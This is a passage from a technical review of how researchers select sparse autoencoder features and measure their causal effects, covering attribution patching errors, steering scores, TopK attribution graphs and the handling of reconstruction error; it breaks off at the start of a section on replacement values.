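The mask therefore looks for a small set of features that reproduces the probe's output, and takes into account how active each feature is. Tiwari and colleagues ran 400 training steps, ablated the top 16 features, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. They compared this with other sets of 16:

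| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and the gradient ranking | 12.1% |
| Directions most similar to the probe's | 6.1% |
| Largest average gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so removing the 16 features the mask found had nearly the same effect. The poor result for gradients isn't evidence against attribution, because that ranking didn't include each feature's activation. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test a ranking by gradient times activation.

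Researchers can also train a mask directly on the patched model's output, as Mueller and colleagues did for MIB. A typical mistake with this method is to reward larger changes in the output, which leads the mask to exclude features with opposing effects. The effects of individual features approximately add up when they are patched together. Suppose three features contribute +3, +1 and −2. Patching all three changes the score by 2, but a mask trained to increase the change will exclude the third feature and produce a change of 4, so the selection appears twice as powerful as the full set.

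Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied this problem for learned directions, such as those found by DAS. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching one learned direction in the final layer moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation vector, because the rest of the vector pushed the answer the other way. Training the direction to match the whole vector's effect, instead of to produce the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess.

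Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test SAE masks, but training a mask for a larger effect also rewards leaving out features that oppose that effect. Testing on new prompts won't reveal this, because the mask leaves out the same features there. Patching the whole vector as well is safer, and any selection that has a larger effect than the whole vector is suspect.

### Labels and interpretability scores

Feature labels are convenient because many published dictionaries already have them, but most labels describe the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the output.

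*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labeled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature is active, then measured how often ablation supported the label. In each of four settings on Pythia models, it took the 150 features most strongly associated with their label tokens and subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream. A label counted as supported if the model got worse at predicting that token, and significantly more so than at predicting other tokens.

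Ablation supported 45% of the testable labels (24% to 58% depending on the setting), compared with 0.5% for similarly active control features. A strong association therefore makes an effect much more likely, but more than half of the labelled features tested still failed. Some may have failed only because their token was too rare for a small effect to reach significance.

Choosing the most selective features may favor those with small causal effects. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares ten features that respond to names. The three most selective, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had selectivity ratios of 321, 165 and 80 to 1 and the three smallest effects when ablated. Across all ten, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, but with so few features, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

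AI agents have the same problem. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a concept, using a tool that reports only activations. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for picking a feature that responds selectively to the concept, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75. The steering gap may be somewhat exaggerated because some of the experts' features came from public steering presets and were already known to steer well.

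The largest study of this question compares whole dictionaries. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe features and then predict which texts would activate them. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined its three ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

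Wang and colleagues ranked SAEs by interpretability and by how well they worked for steering, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where tau was 0.54, and unclear in those with several hundred active features per token. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide for choosing an SAE, and this result doesn't show how well it works for choosing features within one.

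### Scores based on what a feature does

A more direct approach is to amplify each feature briefly and see how the model's predictions change. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. With $p$ for the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the output score is

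$$S_{out}=P_{amplified}-P_{ordinary},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

They also define an input score, the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among its 20 promoted tokens. Features rarely score high on both. In Gemma-2, high input scores are mostly found in early layers and high output scores in late ones. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it doesn't produce coherent text about anything primary. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it makes the model write about hair.

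Removing features with low output scores raised the average number of promoted tokens in the steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test favours the output score, since both count the same tokens. A fairer test is AxBench, a steering benchmark on which a language model judges the text:

| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Result originally reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
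| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench results, but their filtered features scored only 1.9 times as high as their unfiltered ones at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. Prompting the model for the concept scored far higher, above 1.07.

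Wang and colleagues propose a criterion that doesn't depend on a list of promoted tokens. They measure how concentrated the model's predictions are on its $k$ most likely next tokens, and how much this changes when a feature is amplified:

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j,\qquad \Delta C_k=C_k^{amplified}-C_k^{ordinary}$$

They call this change Δ Token Confidence and prefer features with a large change in either direction. It takes one ordinary forward pass and one with the feature amplified. The average steering scores were:

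| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, although the averages in the table imply gains of 13 to 41%. They also steered with several subsets of features and kept the best subset for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several results.

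They then found almost no relationship between an SAE's interpretability and how much feature selection improved its steering, with a tau of −0.07. They take this to mean that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. But they measured the improvement as a percentage, and the same absolute improvement is a smaller percentage for an SAE that already steers well. We therefore can't tell from this result whether interpretable SAEs still steer better after selection.

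Scores of this kind tend to miss features that matter only in context. For example, the prompt "In my experience," has no subject, so a feature that carries a subject's number past a relative clause has no number to carry. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, and many context-dependent features may be in those layers. A feature can also score highly on Δ Token Confidence just by disrupting the model's predictions.

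*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) combines two selection rules. It shortlists 300 features by how much more often they are active on safety-related prompts, then discards those with little effect on the output. All 300 passed the second filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 75 did at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. How well an activation difference works as a first filter can therefore depend on the model.

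### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Activation differences can be misleading. For example, researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions and ordinary text. But worked solutions contain many more phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", so a feature that only detects such phrases will rank highly.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that SAEs are especially prone to this because sparsity favours stable cues. Suppose an activation has a component of size 1 for a recurring word and another of size 1 for the rest of the reasoning, spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each direction gets about 0.1. If the L1 penalty subtracts 0.3 from every coefficient and sets smaller ones to zero, the word's coefficient falls to 0.7 and all the others become zero.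 Real SAEs are more complicated, but the example shows why a single feature might capture the word and miss the reasoning.

To test this, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they did the following:

1. Find the words and short phrases that activate it most in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary text, for example by adding three words at the start or replacing three existing words.
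3. Compare the feature's activation with its activation on the unchanged text.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words. This range includes weak responses, with a Cohen's d as low as 0.2, and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of the candidates had a large response (d of at least 0.8).

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that hadn't responded. For each feature, a language model wrote ordinary texts to activate it. The model also paraphrased reasoning texts so that they would no longer activate it. None of the features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These criteria are strict, and testing a feature known to track something abstract would show whether any feature can meet them.

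This is strong evidence that the labels are wrong, but not that the features have no effect. Inserting words tests what activates a feature, and a feature that detects "wait" could still influence what the model does next. Ma and colleagues steered with only three features and describe the changes as minimal or harmful. One of the three cut accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is a large drop, but they didn't compare it with steering along a random direction, so it may just reflect general damage to the model.

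In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested how features affect the output of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave both models school maths problems with and without three worked examples that encourage step-by-step reasoning. They ranked features by the difference in their coefficients between the two prompts, then copied the top features' coefficients from the step-by-step run into the plain run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They made all patches at the last token in layer 2.

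In Pythia-2.8B, the patches made the correct answer more likely. With the larger dictionary, its log-probability rose by more than 3.2 after two features were patched, then levelled off. In Pythia-70M, the patches did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts produce useful internal features only in a large enough model.

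Each kind of prompt had its own separately trained SAE, so the same feature number refers to unrelated features in the two dictionaries. Unless the features are matched first, the ranking compares unrelated coefficients, and the patch moves a value from one direction to an unrelated one. The model may also pick up which format to use from the worked examples, and patching that information could make the answer more likely without transferring any reasoning.

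### What random selection achieves

Chen and colleagues also patched randomly chosen features, and in Pythia-2.8B these often worked better than the top-ranked ones. They suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The result could also mean that the ranking was uninformative, or that much of the gain did not come from the chosen features. Their patch runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction, so if the baseline is the original activation, the measured gain includes the effect of dropping the reconstruction error. Running the model on the plain run's reconstruction, with no features swapped, would measure that effect separately.

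Random features usually do much worse than selected ones, but how strongly this supports a selection method depends on how the random features were chosen. Tiwari and colleagues drew 16 at random from a dictionary of 16,384, most of which would be inactive on any given token, so almost any sensible selection rule would beat their flip rate of 0.8%. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses controls that are about as active as the selected features, which is a much harder test because these controls could have had an effect.

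Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, also used active controls. They looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and removed those that mainly tracked the format or order of the answers. Changing the remaining features shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing random active features did, and corrected more wrong answers. The model still rarely changed its answer, which shows that selected features can clearly outperform random ones yet explain little of the behaviour.

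Random selection can also test whether a ranking puts the best features first. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the top 50 features from a ranking based on activations and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. Some of the 32 sets would probably beat the top 100 by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence against the ranking.

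Liu and colleagues think the ranking fails because SAEs often split one concept over several similar features, and only some of these get high scores. They therefore add close neighbours of the top features, giving less weight to less similar ones. This improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. The improvements support their explanation, but they are small, so the ranking can't have been missing much.

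### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

Choosing features and measuring their effects on the same prompts makes the effects look larger than they are. A feature's average effect depends partly on which prompts are in the sample, so the top-ranked features tend to be ones whose effects are larger in that sample than in general. Measuring them on the same prompts includes this excess in the result.

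The bias can be large when there are many candidates. Suppose 1,000 features each have an average effect of zero, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.32, and the top 100 will average about 0.18. On new prompts, the same features will average about zero. Random controls chosen without looking at their effects don't have inflated estimates, so the comparison will be biased towards the selected features.

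The solution is to use separate data for each step. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to label features and 20% to test them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used one part of their data to choose features and intervened only on another. But they tested each feature on the ten or fewer examples where it was most active, so its typical effect is probably smaller than the one they measured. They chose examples for the random features in the same way, which keeps the comparison fair.

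Tiwari and colleagues checked part of their result by ranking features on half of the statements and ablating them on the other half. Features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random ones. Without the split, the order was the same, but the gap between the first two groups was larger (10.5% and 5.9%). They didn't report this check for the learned mask, which they trained on the full set of activations. The resulting bias may be small because the mask was trained to match the probe rather than to flip answers, but its 17.6% flip rate still needs to be tested on new statements.

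## How accurate gradient estimates of a feature's effect are

Ranking features by attribution works only if the estimates are close to what real patching would give. In the earlier toy example, changing the plural-noun feature's coefficient from 3 to 0 lowered the score by 1.8, while attribution patching predicted a drop of 1.5. An error of that size would rarely change which features a researcher selects, but a larger one could cause them to miss an important feature.

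### Where the errors come from

The estimate in the toy example was too small because the slope changes as the coefficient falls from 3 to 0. If the slope rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 over that range, its average is 0.6, which gives the true effect. The feature adds its coefficient times a fixed direction to the activation vector. This contribution is linear in the coefficient, so all the curvature comes from later layers.

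Saturation is a more extreme case. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the tokens into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens and the first scores 5 points higher. Its weight is 0.99, and a small change in the lead hardly affects it. If a patch puts the first token 3 points behind, its weight falls by 0.95, but the estimate from the slope at the starting point is a fall of only 0.05.

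Gradient estimates can also fail through cancellation, when a feature raises the score by one route through the network and lowers it by another. If the slopes for the two routes are 0.50 and −0.49, they add up to 0.01, and lowering the feature's coefficient by 3 gives an estimated effect of −0.03. If the first slope stays at 0.50 but the second averages −0.40 over that change, the true effect is −0.30, ten times as large. Kramár and colleagues proposed remedies for both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients for everything else.

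### Averaging the gradient along the path

A more general remedy is the integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues used for their circuits. With the slope averaged over $N$ points, the estimate is:

$$\widehat{IE}_{ig} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_k}\Big)\cdot(a_{patch}-a_{clean}),\qquad a_k = a_{patch}+\tfrac{k}{N}(a_{clean}-a_{patch})$$

With enough points, this approaches the exact effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In the attention example, ten points give a fall of 0.96, compared with the true 0.95.

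Marks and colleagues compared plain attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features and error terms. It underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates. Early features have the most layers after them, so their slopes have the most opportunity to change.

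The drawback is that each layer needs a separate calculation, because changing a feature in an earlier layer also changes features in later ones. Only features in the same layer can share a calculation. With one SAE in each of 26 layers, using ten points per layer takes 260 backward passes per pair of prompts, compared with one for attribution patching.

Moving several parts at once also changes what the method measures, because each part's slope then depends on how far the others have moved. To isolate one part's effect, a researcher has to move only that part. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that doing this for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

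### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang propose a cheaper correction. For a change $\delta$ in an internal value $a$, they split the true effect into three terms:

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a)=\underbrace{\nabla_a m\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta}_{\text{second-order term}}+\underbrace{\Phi(\delta)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as $a$ changes. In the toy example, the slope rises by 0.2 while the coefficient falls by 3, so the second derivative is about −0.067. The second-order term is ½ × (−0.067) × 9 = −0.3, which corrects the estimate from −1.5 to −1.8. The remainder is zero because the slope changes at a constant rate. In the attention example, the correction raises the predicted fall from 0.05 to only 0.26, so most of the error comes from the remainder.

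The Hessian of a large network is far too big to compute, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass through the gradient calculation gives. The corrected estimate takes about three times as long as attribution patching. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one, which reduces their upper bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

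They also define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a m\cdot\delta|}$$

The toy feature scores 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. A score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patch. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

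The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. In the tasks, the model completes a sentence with the indirect object or with a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
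| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction works very well on GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, the changes are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error.

The results on facts are harder to understand. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma-2-2B they agree with each other but are both off by 40%. Extra steps don't seem to help on Pythia-410M either, where integrated gradients with 35 points had an error of 18.5%. Either the score changes very abruptly along the path, or the exact and estimated effects differ for some reason other than curvature.

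Errors are much smaller for a typical attention head, with medians of 4 to 7% in four models, so the most important heads seem to get the worst estimates. For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, which would leave it off many shortlists. The correction moved it up to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher would have known not to trust the original estimate.

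Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix. Attribution patching screens every component, the reliability score flags doubtful estimates, and the correction is applied to those. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. On GPT-2, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit for a reported 28% of the computation.

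Flagging probably saves less computation than that, because the numerator of the score is twice the correction, so computing the score for every component already gives all the corrections. Flagging is more useful for deciding where to use a method that takes more computation, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

### Errors for single SAE features

Zhang and Wang test SAE features in an appendix, although their main text lists them as future work. They patched about 2,500 features at each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Estimates from plain attribution patching correlated almost perfectly with the exact effects (0.9999 and 0.9996), and the correction removed 81 to 86% of the small remaining error.

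A likely reason is that one feature is a small part of an activation vector. Halving a change halves the first-order estimate but cuts the second-order term to a quarter, so smaller changes have smaller relative errors. When Zhang and Wang patched the entire residual stream vector at a layer, the median error was 42% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M. Estimates for a large group of features patched together may therefore be much worse than those for each feature alone.

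These correlations cover one task in a small model, and neither layer is among the earliest, where Marks and colleagues found underestimates. A few features with large effects can also produce a high correlation even if the estimates for many others are poor.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested four model-SAE pairs, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In 91 to 97% of the cases where ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the log-probability of the answer would rise or fall. This is a weaker test than comparing the sizes of the predicted and measured effects, but it covers larger models.

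For comparison, Guo and colleagues used a linear regression of the output on each feature's activation. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35% of cases, while random guessing would be right about half the time. The regression probably did worse because it uses only activations at the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt.

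One example from Guo and colleagues shows how much the two approaches can differ. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by statistical association with the output barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient estimates were close to the measured effects in both cases. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

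### Attribution graphs and the TopK cutoff

An attribution graph uses the same kind of estimate for the connections between features. Each entry is the slope of a later feature's raw encoder number with respect to an earlier feature's coefficient. To predict the effect of setting the earlier feature to zero, a researcher multiplies each of its entries by the change in its coefficient and adds the result to the corresponding later feature's coefficient.

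This prediction covers only the later features that were active before the intervention. That causes trouble with a TopK SAE, where a small change can alter which raw numbers are among the k largest. In this invented example, k is 2 and an intervention slightly changes two of the raw numbers:

| Feature | Raw number before | Raw number after | Coefficient before | True coefficient after | Graph's prediction |
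|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The raw numbers change by at most 0.04, but two coefficients change by about 1 because R replaces Q in the top two. The graph predicts the raw numbers of P and Q perfectly but gets almost all of the change in the coefficients wrong.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that such replacements are very common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs on Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. A milder intervention, reducing a coefficient by 10%, changed the selection in only 19 to 25% of cases.

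Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its raw number and the point where its selection would change. The proposed fix, the margin graph, adds each feature's predicted change to its raw number, even if the feature is inactive, and then applies the TopK rule again. On the main pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, this cut the median error in the coefficient changes from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

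Most of the improvement comes from selecting again. In a control, Li included the inactive features but compared each one with the old cutoff. With this control, averaging over interventions of different strengths gave a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

Better predictions of the coefficients did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb on a subject-verb agreement task. The average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

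Both results can hold because the TopK rule is part of the SAE, while the language model uses the whole activation vector. If Q and R in the example point in perpendicular directions, replacing Q with R moves the SAE's reconstruction by about 1.4, even though the activation vector hardly changes. The reconstruction error must therefore move almost as far in the opposite direction. Li's patch uses the new coefficients but keeps the old error, so nothing cancels the jump in the reconstruction. The ordinary graph leaves out both the jump in the coefficients and the change in the error, and these omissions largely cancel.

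A ReLU SAE has much less of this problem because its coefficients fall smoothly to zero. Features still cross zero in 69% of ablations, but those features account for only 5% of the squared change. With a pair of ReLU SAEs for a version of Pythia-70M, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075, and selecting again reduced it to 0.022. Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs for their Pythia circuits, so changes in selection are unlikely to have distorted their connections much. JumpReLU coefficients jump from zero to a threshold, so graphs built with those SAEs could have the same problem as TopK graphs, though Li didn't measure any.

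None of this affects an estimate of one feature's effect on the output, as long as the gradient passes through the model's own layers rather than through another SAE. For predictions across two layers, Li got an error of 0.053 by following the gradient through the residual stream. Converting the change into SAE coefficients at the layer in between raised the error to 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph.

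The margin graph also loses its advantage when a researcher ablates many features together. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at a token on the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the ordinary graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection had an error of at most 0.124 on this pair, whatever the number of features.

### Exact effects don't always give the best circuit

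Even perfect estimates of individual effects may not identify the best set of parts. The circuit track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, provides some evidence of this. Each method scores the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and MIB builds circuits from the best-scoring connections at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area between this curve and 1, where an area of 0 is best.

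| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

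Exact patching gives the best result on GPT-2 and by far the worst non-random results on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

Suppose features A and B both indicate that the subject is plural, and either is enough for the model to produce "are". Ablating just one doesn't change the score, so each has an exact effect of zero and a threshold excludes both. But ablating both lowers the score by 3, so a circuit without them fails. Integrated gradients can find the pair if A and B shrink together. Halfway along the path, their combined strength is only just enough to produce "are", and after that the score falls as either shrinks further. If this fall is linear, each feature gets an estimate of −1.5. That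 is wrong as the effect of ablating one feature alone, but it is more useful than the exact effect for building a circuit.

The benchmark doesn't distinguish this explanation from the effect of having fewer examples. Taking interactions into account also doesn't guarantee success. The learned mask is learned over all the connections together, but it did worse than attribution patching on the multiple-choice task.

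More accurate estimates usually help, though. When Zhang and Wang ran their multi-step correction on MIB, it beat attribution patching and integrated gradients in five of six settings. The exception was the indirect object task on Gemma-2-2B, where plain attribution patching had the best score on the measure used here. The circuits in these tests all consist of connections between heads and MLP blocks, so the results may differ for SAE features.

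### When to patch a shortlist exactly

Exact patching sometimes takes so little compute that estimates are unnecessary. The public TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M have 16 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has at most 160 features to ablate in one layer. For connections between neighbouring layers, exact calculation can even be faster than estimation. On an A100 GPU, Li measured 10.3 milliseconds for predicting the results of 48 interventions with the margin graph and 2.9 milliseconds for computing them exactly.

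A search across every layer of a larger model takes more compute. Patching each of 100 features on 50 pairs of prompts takes 5,000 forward passes, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all features on the same pairs with about as much compute as 200 passes. Exact patching on that scale is still practical for most models that researchers study with SAEs, and it is worth doing if they plan to name particular features or report the sizes of their effects. If they only need a rough ranking of features in the middle or late layers, the estimates are probably good enough.

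It makes sense to reserve some patches for features with small estimates, especially in early layers or where the reliability score is high, because a shortlist leaves out features whose effects were underestimated.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also use exact patches to correct the estimates they haven't checked. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. The method therefore patches a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, finds the median error, and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when all the patches went to the largest estimates. Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate doesn't change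 their order, so the correction mainly improves the sizes of the estimates and is less useful for finding overlooked components.

The errors in a component's gradient estimates also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects of attention heads in two Qwen models on some prompts, then used the errors they found to correct the estimated average effects on other prompts. This reduced the error in those averages by 75 to 79% on a task about facts. They estimate that the savings make up for the extra measurements within a few thousand prompts, but most studies of SAE features use fewer. Many SAE features are also active on only a few prompts, so learning their typical errors would take longer.

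If the claim is about a set of features, researchers also need to patch the whole set at once, which takes only one more forward pass per prompt.

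## How the design of the intervention changes the measured effect

Two researchers can patch the same features on the same prompts and still report different effects. They may treat the reconstruction error differently, choose different replacement values or output scores, or patch the features one at a time instead of together. They may also use different feature coefficients, since an SAE's encoder is only one way to compute them. Most of these choices change the size of an effect, and a few can create or hide one.

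### What happens to the reconstruction error

Suppose a researcher changes the coefficients of some chosen features $F$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$. One way to put the result back into the model is to replace the whole activation with the SAE's output:

$$\mathbf{x}'_{replace} = \sum_i f_i'\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The other is the feature patch used by Cunningham and colleagues, which keeps the original activation and adds only the decoded change:

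$$\mathbf{x}'_{add} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in F} (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The two vectors differ by exactly $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, the reconstruction error, which the first method throws away. If the researcher then compares the edited run with an ordinary run, the measured effect has two parts. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the unedited reconstruction:

$$m(\mathbf{x}'_{replace}) - m(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{m(\mathbf{x}'_{replace}) - m(\hat{\mathbf{x}})}_{\text{changing the features}} + \underbrace{m(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - m(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{discarding the error}}$$

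The second part is the same whichever features the researcher picks. In this invented example, the ordinary score is 3.0 and the unedited reconstruction scores 2.2:

| Edited run | Compared with | Effect | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without the feature (1.2) | Ordinary run (3.0) | −1.8 | Removing the feature and discarding the error |
| Reconstruction without the feature (1.2) | Unedited reconstruction (2.2) | −1.0 | Removing the feature from a model that has already lost the error |
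| Original activation minus the feature (1.9) | Ordinary run (3.0) | −1.1 | Removing the feature |

With the first comparison, removing a feature that does nothing would seem to lower the score by 0.8, while removing one that had been holding the score down by 0.8 would seem to have no effect. The reconstruction error can easily have an effect this large, since GPT-4's predictions got much worse when Gao and colleagues ran it on reconstructed activations.

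In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edited SAE features in two vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and turned the edited representations back into images to see what each feature stands for. They multiplied a feature's coefficient by $\gamma$ and added only the resulting change, $(\gamma - 1) f_i \mathbf{v}_i$, to the original activation. This leaves the activation unchanged at $\gamma = 1$, whereas replacing it with the SAE's full reconstruction would alter it even without an edit. They edited only the image regions that together held at least 80% of the feature's activation, because editing everywhere could change parts of the image where the feature hardly matters.

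In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured single features using the second comparison in the table, which leaves the reconstruction error out of both runs. The edit has the same size and direction as in the third comparison but starts from a different activation, so the results can differ wherever the later layers respond non-linearly. Hoang and colleagues put the error back when they tested task accuracy.

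Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error can make a counterfactual patch look weaker than it should, because the error still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture about the original prompt. This probably happened in the MIB benchmark. Adding the decoded change is still the better default, since the measured effect then comes only from the features the researcher chose.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

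The replacement value determines how large the edit is as well as what it means. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 3 on the prompt under test, and the score falls by 0.6 for each unit the coefficient loses:

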